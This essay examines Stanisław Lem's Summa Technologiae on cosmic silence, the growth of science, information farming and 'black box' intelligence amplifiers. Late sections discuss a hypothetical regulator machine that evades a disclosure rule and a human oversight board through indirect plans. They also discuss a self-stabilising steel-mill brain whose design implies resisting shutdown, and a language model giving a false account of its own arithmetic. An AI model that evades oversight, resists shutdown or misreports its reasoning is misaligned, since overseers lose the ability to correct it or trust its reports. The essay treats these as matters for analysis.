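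The obvious way to explain the silence was to assume that civilisations have shorter lifetimes. If they arise at a steady rate, the number alive at any moment is proportional to how long each one lasts, and the distance between neighbours grows as the cube root of the factor by which lifetimes are reduced. Lifetimes a hundred times shorter therefore put neighbours not quite five times as far apart, or about fifty light-years. For neighbours to be a thousand light-years apart, far enough that nobody would expect to have heard anything yet, civilisations have to last less than about twenty thousand years.

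### Von Hoerner's estimate

Von Hoerner listed four things that could end a civilisation: the extinction of all life on its planet, the extinction of higher life only, mental or physical degeneration, and a loss of interest in science and technology. According to Time magazine, he reasoned that the same motives that encourage science, a fight for supremacy and a desire for an easy life, would in many cases lead to scientific warfare or to decay through soft living.

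He gave each cause a probability, which Lem calls arbitrary, and calculated that civilisations last 6,500 years on average and are about 1,000 light-years apart, so we would have to wait two thousand years for the answer to a question. The first civilisation we contacted would most probably be 12,000 years old, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of being at our own stage.

The chance of self-destruction was 65 per cent. Lem takes this to mean destruction at roughly our present stage, before a civilisation has built anything visible from far away. If the civilisations that destroy themselves last only a century or two, the remaining 35 per cent must last about 18,000 years each to bring the average lifespan up to 6,500 years. Hardly any civilisation would have a lifespan close to that average.

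The last of the four causes, a loss of interest in science, does not kill anyone. People may live on happily and merely stop transmitting. In a later paper von Hoerner wrote that the present dominance of science and technology was most probably "just one link in a long chain", and that other interests, which nobody can now predict, would replace it. Lem prefers a similar answer, although he treats von Hoerner mainly as a prophet of doom.

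### Survivors and fears

Lem calls von Hoerner's universe a statistical hell and says he rejects it "not because it is too terrifying but because it is too naïve". His main argument is that a statistical law has exceptions. Suppose that 990 million of the galaxy's billion planets have short technological eras and that, of the remaining ten million, only a thousand escape the law. Those thousand would have hundreds of millions of years in which to spread, as the few surviving lines of animals spread after the others had died out, and we should see their works. Unlike a few very fast molecules in a tepid gas, a few very old civilisations would transform a galaxy. Early death can therefore explain the silence only if it happens to every civilisation, and Lem thinks this turns a statistical rule into fate.

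Whether any civilisation grows very old depends on how its risk of ending changes with age. Suppose that every civilisation runs the same risk each year and that the average life is 6,500 years. Of a billion civilisations, about two hundred would then reach the age of 100,000, and the chance that even one would reach a million is practically zero. This would happen without any law limiting a civilisation's life, just as a lump of a short-lived radioactive element disappears although no law forbids a single atom from lasting.

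Lem therefore needs the risk to fall as a civilisation ages, and he argues that it does. People become more likely to die as they age because of how their bodies are built, but he sees no equivalent in societies. He expects an old civilisation to be safer than a young one because it knows more and controls its own homeostasis better. This is his real disagreement with von Hoerner.

Recent models often assume a constant risk. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a number of people or groups, E, each with a probability P of destroying the civilisation in any one year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and the average lifetime is about 1/(E × P) years. With a thousand groups, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year, a civilisation lasts about a thousand years on average. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence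 of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) also keeps the probability of self-annihilation constant, though it notes that no evidence explicitly suggests that intelligent life will destroy itself. If knowledge gives more people dangerous tools, E rises and the risk grows as the civilisation ages. Lem does not show, as he would need to, that knowledge protects people faster than it arms them.

Lem also complains that von Hoerner was "dressing modern man's anxieties" in cosmic masks. The 1960s standoff between two equally matched blocs resulted from particular events. Had Hitler kept the Jewish physicists and backed their research, Lem suggests, one power might have dominated the planet, and after a number of wars humanity might have been decimated but united. Other planets would have different histories, and many would never produce two rivals able to destroy each other.

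The historical part of this charge holds up. Drake's equation for the number of civilisations we might hear from includes their average lifetime, and *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) connects the very low early guesses, some only a hundred years, with the fear of nuclear war. According to this paper, von Hoerner and other early enthusiasts for the search thought that as many as 99 per cent of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact. Shklovsky, Lem's guide to the whole subject, eventually gave up on the search for the same reason. The 2017 estimate based on biotechnology also fits the pattern, with a newer fear. Still, the bomb was real, and people can fear something that is likely to kill them. Lem has explained why astronomers found short lifetimes plausible, but he has not shown that lifetimes are long.

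### Rare, short-lived or unrecognisable

If civilisations do not die young, they may be rare. The Russian scientist Baumsztejn, whom Lem discusses, thought that civilisations last for billions of years but hardly ever arise. A single cod egg has almost no chance of becoming a fish, yet out of three million eggs one or two will. Likewise, a billion planets might yield a few civilisations, or only ours. Lem answers that an egg that fails is finished, whereas evolution that fails in one direction takes another, like a river going round an obstacle. If primates had not produced an intelligent species, rodents might have. In Lem's view, Baumsztejn had shown only that *human beings* are unlikely to have appeared twice.

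Lem does not think that intelligence is inevitable. Insects make up three-quarters of animal species and have had as long as the vertebrates to develop it, but they have not. He still rejects the idea that civilisations are extremely rare. The Sun is an average star in an average part of a typical spiral galaxy, and he infers that our civilisation is probably typical too. This inference is weak because, however rare intelligent life is, anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it arose. Finding ourselves on such a planet therefore tells us little about how many others there are.

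Lem prefers the explanation that civilisations are common and last a long time, but grow exponentially only during a short early phase, after which their paths diverge. He mocks the assumption that a more advanced civilisation must have more of whatever we have now. A caveman asked about life on other planets would have hoped for large, well-made flints, and an ancient Greek perhaps for galleys with very long oars. Konior singles out the resulting question of whether an advanced civilisation might need the best regulation rather than the most energy.

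We might also fail to recognise signs of other civilisations. A message that uses the full capacity of a radio channel, with no repetition, looks like noise to anyone without the code, so our telescopes may already be receiving fragments of their conversations. Astronomers also follow Occam's razor, the rule against unnecessary assumptions, and will always try a natural cause first. Lem thinks they are right to do so, although it means they could observe a miracle and have to explain it as something else.

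Lem overlooks a serious difficulty here. He argued against von Hoerner that a thousand exceptions would have filled the galaxy with visible works. By the same reasoning, all old civilisations, not just most, must stop expanding, or all must expand in ways that we mistake for nature. Yet although Lem refuted von Hoerner by pointing to a very small fraction of exceptions, he says that only a very small fraction of civilisations continue to grow exponentially, and calls this a matter of probability, not fate.

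The evidence has not settled the matter. Almost two decades after Drake's search, Gearhart asked von Hoerner, in *von Hoerner on SETI*, whether the silence meant failure, and he replied that twenty years was a very short time. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) and *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) still treat the lifetime of civilisations as crucial. The 2020 paper calls it a big unknown and calculates that if the average is below 1,030 years, neighbouring civilisations are too far apart to exchange messages before one of them is gone. Lem returned to the silence in *Golem XIV*, where a machine explains it differently.

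### The information barrier

Lem then turns from astronomy to Earth to look for something that could end exponential growth everywhere without a catastrophe. He proposes the information barrier, a shortage of scientists that he thinks will force people to build cybernetic machines. His main source was Derek de Solla Price, a historian who used quantitative methods to study science. Price (1965) found that the growth of science had been "spectacularly regular" for nearly three hundred years.

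According to Lem, the number of journals doubles every fifteen years, the number of scientists every ten, and the number of discoveries only every thirty. He thinks of science as a channel that carries information from the world to civilisation. Each new scientist widens the channel a little but also finds more to investigate, which calls for more scientists. This positive feedback ends when the supply of people runs out. Lem expects growth to begin slowing in thirty to seventy years, which from 1964 means between 1994 and 2034.

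Lem miscalculates the growth in the number of journals. He says that there are about 100,000 and that at the present rate there will be a million in 2000. With a doubling every fifteen years, the total would reach only about 530,000 after the 36 years to 2000, and a million in about 2014. The mistake probably arose because Price put the doubling time at ten to fifteen years, as Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. Doubling every ten years would give about 1.2 million journals by 2000, so Lem seems to have stated the slow rate and calculated with something near the fast one. His starting figure is also doubtful. Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out that Price's graph shows the number of journals founded, including those that had since closed.

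Lem also says that in about fifty years every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist. In the early 1960s there were somewhat more than a million scientists among about three billion people. Five doublings would have produced about forty million scientists, and at that rate it would take well over a century for everyone to become one. His main point still holds, because growth has to slow down long before then.

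Lem's three rates also imply that discoveries per scientist keep falling, a point he mentions but doesn't develop. In thirty years the number of scientists grows eightfold while the number of discoveries doubles, so discoveries per scientist halve every fifteen years. This would happen even if the supply of new scientists never ran out. On Lem's figures, the decline matters at least as much as the shortage of scientists, which he presents as the crisis.

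Slower science would be dangerous partly because a civilisation depends on fuel that will run out. It needs a certain amount of knowledge before it can use the next source of energy, and each step has been harder than the one before. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, Lem says, people would hardly have developed atomic energy in the middle of the twentieth, because that took enormous power. He thinks unused discoveries could keep industry advancing for about another hundred years, after which the needs of a growing population would turn stagnation into decline.

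The other danger is having to choose which research to pursue. Lem compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys every ticket wins every prize, but someone who buys half might win nothing. The comparison fails if the tickets are picked at random, because half of them would almost certainly include about five hundred winners. It works only if the prizes are clustered and the buyer has to skip whole clusters. Research may well be like that, since a government that closes down a field loses every discovery that field would have produced.

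Lem had accused von Hoerner of mistaking the worries of his own time for a law of the universe, but the same objection applies to Lem, since the rapid growth of scientific literature was also a worry of the 1960s. Lem's argument does have the advantage of resting on a measured trend, and its premise that exponential growth cannot continue for millions of years is hard to deny. But it doesn't follow that the growth of information must be what limits every civilisation.

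### Losing and drawing against Nature

Lem describes what comes next as a game between Civilisation and Nature, which Civilisation can win, draw or lose.

A civilisation loses to the information barrier if it gives up studying everything and concentrates on a few subjects. Each of these then divides into new specialities that also lack researchers, so the civilisation has to keep dropping subjects. Some civilisations might have no one to spare for astronomy, which would be another reason for the silence of the universe. But the sciences depend on one another, and restricting physics harms chemistry and medicine. A civilisation might learn to survive disturbances in its star and be helpless against an epidemic, or stop studying its history and forget its past. Over thousands of years civilisations would diverge like species, and their early choices would become harder and harder to reverse.

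Lem argues that members of such a society would lose freedom as well, and that it might become necessary to limit births and the choice of profession. If a society's survival depends on a few kinds of research and there are too few people to do them, somebody will start telling people what to study. He doesn't think such a society must collapse, and pictures centuries of rises and falls. He still counts this outcome as a defeat, because people have to make decisions whose results may not appear for hundreds of years.

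A civilisation could also reach a draw with Nature. If it had secured its energy for millions of years and realised that it would never fully understand Nature, it might stop trying. It could then build "a world within a world", an artificial reality with no direct connection to the material one, and shut itself inside. Lem calls this "encystment", after the way some small organisms enclose themselves in a protective wall. The wall would keep out the excess of natural information, and the inhabitants would produce a different kind of information for themselves. They would go on living and developing, but nobody outside could tell.

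In a note, Lem names the isolation of civilisations as the most probable explanation of the silence, and says he chose it as the main hypothesis while writing the book. No law of nature prohibits encystment, a civilisation's withdrawal into a protective shell, in the way that one prohibits perpetual motion. But his own definition of homeostasis counts against it. A stable system has to react to changes in its surroundings, and a civilisation that has stopped studying the universe will not foresee the next change.

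### Why artificial scientists would not be enough

Lem thinks that building artificial scientists to relieve a shortage of human ones would only postpone the crisis, because the structure of science would stay the same and the number of machines could not increase for ever. The rates he quotes support this, since if it takes eight times as many scientists to double the discoveries, it would presumably take eight times as many machines.

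In the seventh chapter Lem also argues that a computer looking for theories by trying everything would soon be overwhelmed. He says that a machine performing a million operations a second would need about two hours for five variables, while thirty thousand such machines would need several dozen years for six. He describes the machine as going through all the values of the variables, but his figures fit a search through every possible *rule* connecting yes-or-no variables. Five such variables allow about four billion rules, which would take one machine a little over an hour. Six allow about eighteen billion billion, which would take thirty thousand machines some twenty years.

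The human brain is not a promising model either. A slalom skier controls far more variables at once than a mathematician at work, but does so automatically and only for the skier's own body. Conscious thought can handle very few variables, so it needs the support of mathematics and copes badly with societies or the weather. A real victory would therefore need something other than more brains. One possibility is an intelligence amplifier, a machine that multiplies mental power as a crane multiplies muscle power, though Lem prefers a solution that does not involve the brain.

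### Growing theories

Enormously complicated processes happen in nature without any formulas. Lem says that if chemists tried to write down every reaction by which a fertilised egg becomes an adult, the equations would not fit on the surface of all the continents and oceans. Yet the egg develops by itself. He asks whether a scientific theory could grow in the same way, and calls the idea information farming.

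Evolution already collects information without a mind, and Lem explains how with a children's game. Each child gets a packet containing a cape in some shade of grey and has to run down a dark grey corridor past a window, where a marksman shoots peas. Anyone who gets through passes the packet on to the next group. After several rounds only dark grey capes are left. The packets now contain information about the colour of the walls, although no child wrote it down. Whatever a child learned about running fast or keeping low is lost, since only the packet is passed on.

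On Lem's farm, the rule that the fittest survive becomes "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives". It would work as follows:

1. Scientists choose a process to study and pick out its important variables in the usual way. Chemists then make a huge number of large molecules that grow by absorbing material from a liquid, and whose growth seems to run parallel to the process.
2. The molecules pass through a series of containers, each with a "sieve". This is a device connected to the real process by sensors, which turns the current state of the process into particles of a matching chemical form.
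3. Molecules that have grown into the state that the process has actually reached fit these particles and bind to them, much as antibodies bind to their targets. They go on to the next container, and the farmers discard the rest. The survivors at the end are a working model of that process.
4. The farmers do the same for every other process of the same class, which in Lem's example takes seven hundred million separate models.
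5. They then breed a second generation, which models the first generation and not the world. Each of these molecules leaves out some of the variables. Those that have left out something important soon go wrong, and the sieves remove them. If the survivors all have practically the same structure, it contains only what the whole class has in common, and this is a theory.

Theories of different classes could then compete to produce a more general one. Unlike the tree of life, which branched from one cell into millions of species, this process would start with millions of facts and narrow towards a single theory, though Lem doubts that it could ever reach one.

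He is candid about the weaknesses. Nobody knew how to make the molecules or what to make them from, and he compares himself to a teacher of dragon-fighting whose pupil could not find a dragon. Even if chemists solved this problem, others would remain. With so many candidates, some will survive by luck. If each sieve could tell ten states apart, a trillion molecules responding at random would still leave about one survivor after twelve sieves, so the series must be much longer than that. The sieves also have to follow the real process at its own speed, so the method suits bacteria better than stars. And although Lem wanted to get information out of Nature without passing it through a brain, people still choose what to study and which variables to begin with.

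### How the forecast has fared

Lem has proved more accurate about when growth would slow than about why. Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, put the number of titles in 2001 at about 16,000, and cites UNESCO surveys that found five to six million researchers in the world. The journal figure is far below Lem's million mostly because Mabe estimated only journals that were still appearing. If the number of researchers had doubled every ten years from a little over a million, it would have passed sixteen million by 2001. The survey figures suggest a doubling about every sixteen years, although the definitions of a scientist may differ. Growth had therefore already slowed by the beginning of the period in which Lem expected the bend. Researchers were still only about one in a thousand of the population, so money and jobs are likelier limits than a shortage of people.

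Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four publication databases and found that the scientific literature has grown by an average of 4.1 per cent a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling about every seventeen years. That is close to the rate Lem gave for journals, and no general saturation had set in.

Lem's least noticed figure has held up best. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) compared the number of researchers with the progress they achieved in several areas of the American economy. The regular doubling of computer chip density had come to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. Lem's rates for scientists and discoveries imply a halving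 every fifteen years. His calculation counts discoveries and theirs measures economic growth, but both imply that more and more people are needed to keep the pace.

In 2026 AI systems prove theorems, write software, and design and carry out experiments, often with many copies working on one problem. The supply of these artificial scientists depends on chips and electricity rather than the birth rate, so the particular shortage that Lem feared may never occur. They might still only postpone the crisis. A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers is ten doublings, which at the rate he described would postpone it by roughly a hundred years. This estimate assumes that each machine does only as much as one human scientist. If the machines become much better than people, they are intelligence amplifiers, which Lem counted among the ways of winning.

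Weather forecasting, a task Lem thought too complicated for the brain, has come closest to information farming so far. Forecasters now use neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, alongside the equations of physics. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with decades of weather records and keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. This is the principle of Lem's sieve in software. The trained network predicts the weather without giving anyone a law of the weather, so it corresponds to his first generation of molecules and not to the second, which was supposed to leave out everything unimportant. Lem compared the technologist to a gardener who picks apples without asking how the tree made them. He said scientists regarded this attitude as a sin, and he expected them to change their minds.

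## Intelligence amplifiers and black boxes: machines nobody understands

Lem's gardener doesn't need to understand the tree because he already has one. In the fourth chapter of *Summa*, "Intelectronics", Lem asks whether engineers could build a machine cleverer than themselves without understanding it. He wanted such a machine because science was heading for the information barrier and because he thought industry and trade would become too complicated for people to manage.

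### Lifting oneself by the hair

Lem thinks that building a machine cleverer than its builders only seems impossible. It seems so because engineers usually decide what a machine will do before they build it, and the programme they write would fix the limits of its intelligence. Lem compares the apparent difficulty to lifting oneself off the ground by one's own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet.

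Lem took the project from Ashby, the builder of the homeostat. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that intelligence tests find hardly anyone with a quotient above 150 and nobody above 200. He argued that looking for a genius to solve our problems was therefore as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves. Watt's steam engine had changed physical work. A workman of the 1950s had about a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles supplied a tenth of one, and Ashby calculated that the same ratio applied to intelligence would give "an I.Q of a million". Lem more modestly took a machine a hundred times as strong as a person and arrived at an "intelligence quotient of 10,000". Neither number means much, because the quotient ranks people against one another, and someone who scores 140 is not twice as clever as someone who scores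 70.

Ashby's case that such a machine is possible depends on his view of intelligence as selection. Producing answers is easy, he says, because any random process will eventually produce all of them. If we read each air molecule's turns to the left or right as binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in one cubic centimetre produce the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce nonsense just as readily, so the output is useless without the ability to reject the nonsense, which is what distinguishes a mathematician from a doodling child.

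Selection can also happen in two stages, which is how Ashby gets more out of the machine than the designer put in. He imagines choosing between the only two plumbers he knows and asking his secretary to telephone one of them. He makes one yes-or-no choice, but the secretary then picks that plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is equivalent to nearly sixteen such choices. Similarly, the designer of an intelligence amplifier would specify only the conditions a solution must meet, and the machine would keep making random changes to the system it was connected to until those conditions held. Ashby's homeostat already did this on a small scale, with about 300,000 random settings to try. As a larger problem, he suggested finding an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

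Ashby knew that nobody could try every combination of settings for a problem with a thousand parts and a hundred possible settings for each. But if the parts do not affect one another, a machine can settle them one at a time, and at one trial a second it would finish in little more than a day. He hoped that many social and economic problems would have independent parts like this.

Lem adopted the amplifier as a goal, but later in the chapter he doubts that intelligence is only selection. Ashby's machine could weigh far more options than a person can. Lem says it would help someone at a fork in the road, but not someone who first had to guess that there was a road. His example of such a guess is the idea in physics that processes happen in separate steps. Ashby could reply that a random source would produce this idea along with every other. But the calculation about the air works only because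 somebody had already chosen an alphabet of fifty symbols and a line of thirteen places, and a new theory may need symbols that nobody has thought of.

### Water fleas and a ditch

Lem's solution is to build the intelligence amplifier without first having a theory of how it works. Engineers could treat it as a black box, a device known only by its inputs and outputs. He asks why it should matter that nobody understands its inner workings if it behaves like an intellect with an IQ of 10,000.

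To make this sound less absurd, Lem describes an aquarium with a colony of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim by beating tiny hairs. Someone adds powdered iron to the water, and the ciliates swallow it with their food, so a magnet outside the tank now affects how they move. The magnetic field is the input and the colony's movement is the output. Nobody could draw the plan of a single ciliate, yet the experimenter has made a system out of them that responds to signals.

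Lem adds that somebody had really done this, but the closest experiment on record failed. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) describes how Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in management, hid iron filings in dead leaves and fed them to water fleas, which are small crustaceans rather than single-celled organisms. The animals expelled the iron faster than Beer could get them to eat more, and the water filled with tiny magnets. Beer also tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that reacts to light. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, Andrew Pickering's history of the British cyberneticists, the *Euglena* tended to lie still, and Beer moved on to a tank of assorted pond life, hoping to find something that could run a factory. Lem may have merged the two experiments. He admits that work of this kind had not yet led to any breakthrough.

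His other illustration is a man who wants to cross a ditch. A conventional engineer would not try until he had measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and worked out how the cerebellum controls a jump. Lem's unorthodox technologist jumps, and if he lands on the far side, he has solved the problem. His brain must have done the equivalent of very complicated mathematics, but he cannot write any of it down, because different parts of the brain handle symbols and control the legs. Lem wants the amplifier to work like the jumper and turn inputs into correct outputs without putting anything into words or formulas. Beer had the same idea about computing with dishes of chemicals. He told an audience in 1960 that "you do not want the answer" and only want to use it.

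The jumper finds out at once whether he has succeeded, but the owner of an amplifier might not. Results are a good substitute for understanding when anyone can recognise a good result. However, people want an amplifier for problems beyond them, where a wrong answer may look much like a right one for years.

### What makes a box black

People once understood both what their tools did and how they worked, as with a hammer or a bow. Today no one person understands every device in use, but someone understands each one, so Lem says that society as a whole still has the knowledge. Society would lack this knowledge of black boxes, because not even their designers would know how they worked. He thinks each of us already has a black box, the brain. We can raise an arm without knowing anything about nerves, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could move, whether or not they could explain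 how.

According to Lem, very complex systems such as the brain or society have no algorithm. He stretches the word beyond its ordinary meaning, a list of steps for solving a problem, to mean a description that lets someone predict each later state of a system and that gives the same result every time. An engineer's calculations for a bridge are an example, though the bridge may still collapse under a load nobody allowed for. Society has no such description because people may behave differently when the same situation recurs.

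Lem conflates behavior that doesn't repeat with behavior that can't be described. A die need not show the same number twice, yet it is easy to describe. When a situation recurs, society behaves differently largely because people remember the first time, so the situation is not really the same. Society is hard to predict because one would have to know so much about its present state, and Lem himself grants that it behaves in some determinate way that symbols could represent.

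Lem also wavers about why nobody would understand the black box. When he defines it, he says the designer will not know the formula linking inputs to outputs, mainly because the designer will not need it. A few pages later, writing about a machine that runs an economy, he says that no one *can* know it. The difference matters in practice, because engineers could open and study a box they had merely neglected, but would be helpless with one that was beyond understanding.

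### A steel mill without religion

Beer ran the operational research and cybernetics department of United Steel in Sheffield. In June 1960, at a symposium at the University of Illinois, he complained that the automatic factories of the day resembled a dog whose higher brain had been surgically disconnected from the rest of its nervous system. They had reflexes, he said, but could not adapt, and a change in the market would kill them. He proposed giving the factory a brain so that it could keep itself alive as an organism does. According to *The Cybernetic Brain*, he got as far as a simulation at a rolling mill in Templeborough, with human managers standing in for the brain. Nineteen kinds of data about orders, stocks, production and money went into twelve daily measurements, which his staff plotted on boards in an operations room.

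Lem, who mistakes Beer for an American, discusses the finished design, in which a brain would keep the mill stable as the supply of labour, coal and ore and the demand for steel changed. He reports that some experts found it lacked "religion". Hancock traces this to a doctor at the symposium, who objected that the brain seemed to have no religion and asked whether it wanted to be evil or good.

Lem takes the doctor's side. An organism's only standard of value is its own survival, whatever the harm to other organisms, and no biologist calls a hungry predator wicked. Lem asks whether a mill that works like an organism may devour its competitors. Should it aim for the most steel or the most profit? If new technology makes steel unnecessary, should the urge to survive lead it to rebuild itself as a plastics factory, and if so, why plastics? Beer, the designer, had left this kind of question open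 and had not yet settled which quantity the brain was supposed to keep within limits.

According to Lem, Beer avoided the difficulty by placing the brain under a board of owners, who would make the general decisions while the brain only carried them out in the best way. Lem answers that the brain will still make moral decisions. If the best organisation of the mill requires fewer workers or lower pay, the brain will lay people off or cut their wages, although no board member decided that those people should lose their jobs.

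Things get worse when other companies install their own brains. If each brain needs a human manager's approval before it bankrupts a competitor, it no longer regulates itself, which was the point of building it. If it doesn't need approval, one of them may be so effective that it ruins all its rivals and brings down the country's economy.

Lem argues that a machine programmed to serve the workers' interests as well as the mill's would be a different machine, and a less efficient producer than one programmed to serve only the mill. A labour law that applied to every firm would protect the workers, but it might shift the harm to competitors or to steelmakers abroad. Nobody could rely on the box for a warning, because it has no information about whom it is harming.

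Lem makes the mill sound more mysterious than it is. Dismissals are outputs, so anyone can count them without understanding what goes on inside the box. His argument applies better to remote effects, such as a town that slowly empties after the mill has driven out its rivals. He concedes that human managers often fail to foresee such effects too, but people can question a manager along the way and expect an answer.

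### Two harmless medicines

If the regulators of individual firms do damage, a government might put another regulator above them. It would govern machines rather than people, and its programme would make the lower regulators obey labour law, treat competitors fairly and reduce unemployment. Lem expects such a machine to learn from its mistakes and lead the country through some terrible crises as it learns. But he allows that it might eventually know far more than all the economists put together.

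The economist Friedrich Hayek, who heard Beer speak in Illinois and admired the talk, had argued since the 1930s that no planner could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Lem grants his regulator that knowledge and shows that the regulator is still dangerous.

Suppose, Lem says, that the economy has finally become stable, but the regulator's forecasts show that the population is growing faster than the supply of goods, so the standard of living will start to fall, perhaps next year or perhaps in thirty years. The regulator also receives a report about a harmless chemical that leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. It decides to put tiny doses into the drinking water. The plan would work only in secret, because people would otherwise drink from rivers and wells.

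To prevent such secrecy, the designers require the regulator to publish every change it intends to make. They have also set up a human advisory board that can stop it, and the board blocks the plan for the water. Lem thinks few cases will be so clear. Usually the board will not know whether to intervene, and if it intervenes too often, nobody is regulating the economy any more. It is also unclear whose interests the board represents. Lem remarks that an American board would have stopped free health care, as Congress had stopped President Kennedy.

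After a few vetoes the regulator tries other approaches. It might arrange the economy so that people marry late or gain by having few children. If this is not enough, it will find a more indirect method. Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene reduces fertility only in people who also carry a second mutated gene, which has spread because men have been taking a cure for baldness. The regulator promotes the tooth medicine, more and more people carry both genes, and the birth rate falls.

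The regulator has not broken the rule about publication. It contains no information about genes and has only found a statistical link, one of a vast number it searches for, between the use of the tooth medicine and slower population growth. It reports this link to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals, but they find no effect on fertility because the animals are not also taking a baldness remedy, and they let the programme continue. Lem says that in a hundred years people might find that their prosperity had come with a short tail on every sixth child. Or they might have become less intelligent on average, because intelligent people are harder to regulate.

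Both safeguards fail because each depends on somebody knowing what the plan will do. A disclosure rule can extract only the information the machine contains, and the board can reject only the dangers it thinks to test for. The example also shows what is wrong with Ashby's hope that social problems could be divided into separate parts. The board tests the medicine on its own, as he would have recommended for speed, but the harm comes from the combination. A thousand medicines form about half a million pairs and more than 160 million groups of three.

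The biology is weak, however. Chemicals that cause mutations damage genes more or less at random and would not produce the same change in everyone. It would also take generations for the two genes to become common, so the regulator would have had no link to find when it began promoting the medicine. Lem acknowledges this kind of problem in a note to another chapter, where he says that a machine that works by trial and error fails when the harm comes late, as it does with radioactivity. The board was also careless, because it dropped the right clue when the animal tests found no cause. It could have compared the families of men who had taken the baldness cure with those of men who had not. But Lem's example would work as well with two policies whose effects appeared within a year or two, and a board that followed up every suspicious correlation would soon have no time for anything else.

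Lem concludes that people could build a black box to regulate society but should not. A society's goals change, and the regulator would go on pursuing the old ones. People also want to know about the system as a whole, whereas a regulator works best if each part of the system has only the information it needs for its own task. He recommends using black boxes to experiment with models of society while leaving the decisions "in human hands".

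### Advisers who need advisers

The last part of the chapter makes this recommendation look hopeless. Lem calls a machine that creates theories a "gnostic machine", a phrase Konior later used as the title of an essay about him. Such a machine might produce a theory of society with so many variables that no one could hold the equations in mind. It could simplify the theory, as the sage in a fairy tale kept reducing a library for an ignorant king until a few large books remained. But those books were still too difficult for the king, and they had lost most of the library's content.

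Machines that manage the economy present a similar problem. Lem expects people to need a coordinating machine in each region and others above them, and the machines' results will sometimes conflict. The human controllers cannot settle a dispute involving thousands of variables without consulting machines of their own, whose results may differ too. The controller ends up carrying results from one machine to another and tossing a coin if they conflict. Lem says that a law against machines too complex for their controllers would be pure fiction, because the economy would soon need them. He expects the machines to give only advice, not orders, but after a few painful experiences of ignoring it, humanity would always listen, like a well-behaved child.

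Lem argues that a machine either handles no more variables than a person can, in which case there is no reason to build it, or handles more, in which case nobody can judge what it produces. But judging an answer is often much easier than finding it. A simple program can check a finished proof line by line, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity. People can keep control in fields that have a reliable check like this. Economic policy, the case Lem cared about most, has none, so his pessimism about it is reasonable.

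### Why Lem expected no revolt

Lem nevertheless scorns the fear that machines will rise against us. He calls it an old myth, "a satanic one", and says that no intelligence amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He also dismisses the idea of artificial human beings. Physicists know how to turn mercury into gold, as the alchemists dreamed of doing, but they don't bother, because they have found more interesting things to do. He says engineers will one day be able to copy a human brain but won't, for the same reason.

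Lem allows that a machine past some threshold of complexity might develop something like a personality, but it would be utterly unlike ours. He expects dangers that no one in his time could imagine, and thinks people overlook them because they are watching for medieval demons in the form of machines.

His examples support half of this. The regulator and the steel mill do great harm without any malice or wish for power. Lem says that if such machines took over one area of life after another, people might see greed in it, but the greed would exist only in their minds. The absence of malice is not very reassuring, though, because a regulator that responds to each veto with a less recognisable plan is as difficult for the board to deal with as a cunning opponent.

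The steel mill is a harder case for Lem. Beer designed it to survive, and it counteracts anything that threatens its stability. If demand for steel disappeared, the owners might want to close the mill, and closure would be another disturbance for its brain to counteract. Lem asks only whether the mill would switch to plastics, not whether it would resist being shut down, although resistance follows from the design and requires no hatred of human beings. His denial of a revolt is therefore convincing about machines' motives but much less so about what they might do.

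Lem was wrong about the demand for artificial people. The only use he could foresee for robots with near-human personalities was in brothels, an idea he took from a novel by the American writer Fritz Leiber. Companies now sell artificial companions to the public. The language models behind them learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their makers then train them to converse like a helpful person.

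Lem considered how to tell whether such a conversation partner has a mind. He imagines a planet-sized gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers. It laughs when someone tells it a joke but cannot retell the joke in its own words. Its annoyed designer keeps improving it and puts each old model in a museum, until the ten-thousandth is an intelligent machine. No one could identify the model in which consciousness began, so Lem infers that it must come by degrees. Today's language models can retell the joke, so they are not gramophones, but Lem's story does not settle where in the series they belong.

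### Trained networks

Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. The main resemblance is real, since nobody writes the numbers that training produces, and a network's makers find out what it can do by testing it.

Brown makes Lem sound more certain than he was. Lem discussed the perceptron, an early neural network that could learn to recognise letters and digits, and called it an important step towards machines that read. But he did not say it would develop into an intelligence amplifier. He expected to find the material for black boxes in chemistry, living cells or the physics of solids, and his scheme for information farming also relied on molecules.

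This difference matters because engineers can examine a network on a digital computer in ways they cannot examine a tank of water fleas. They can read every number in it, run it again on the same input, and change one part to see what happens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced the steps between a question and an answer in Claude, the company's language model. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of its internal signals estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Unlike Lem's jumper, who could not explain the jump at all, the model gave a fluent but false explanation.

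The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence so far favours the milder of Lem's two accounts of why nobody understands the box. People can understand parts of a trained network, but the work is slow, and the makers can sell the network without doing it.

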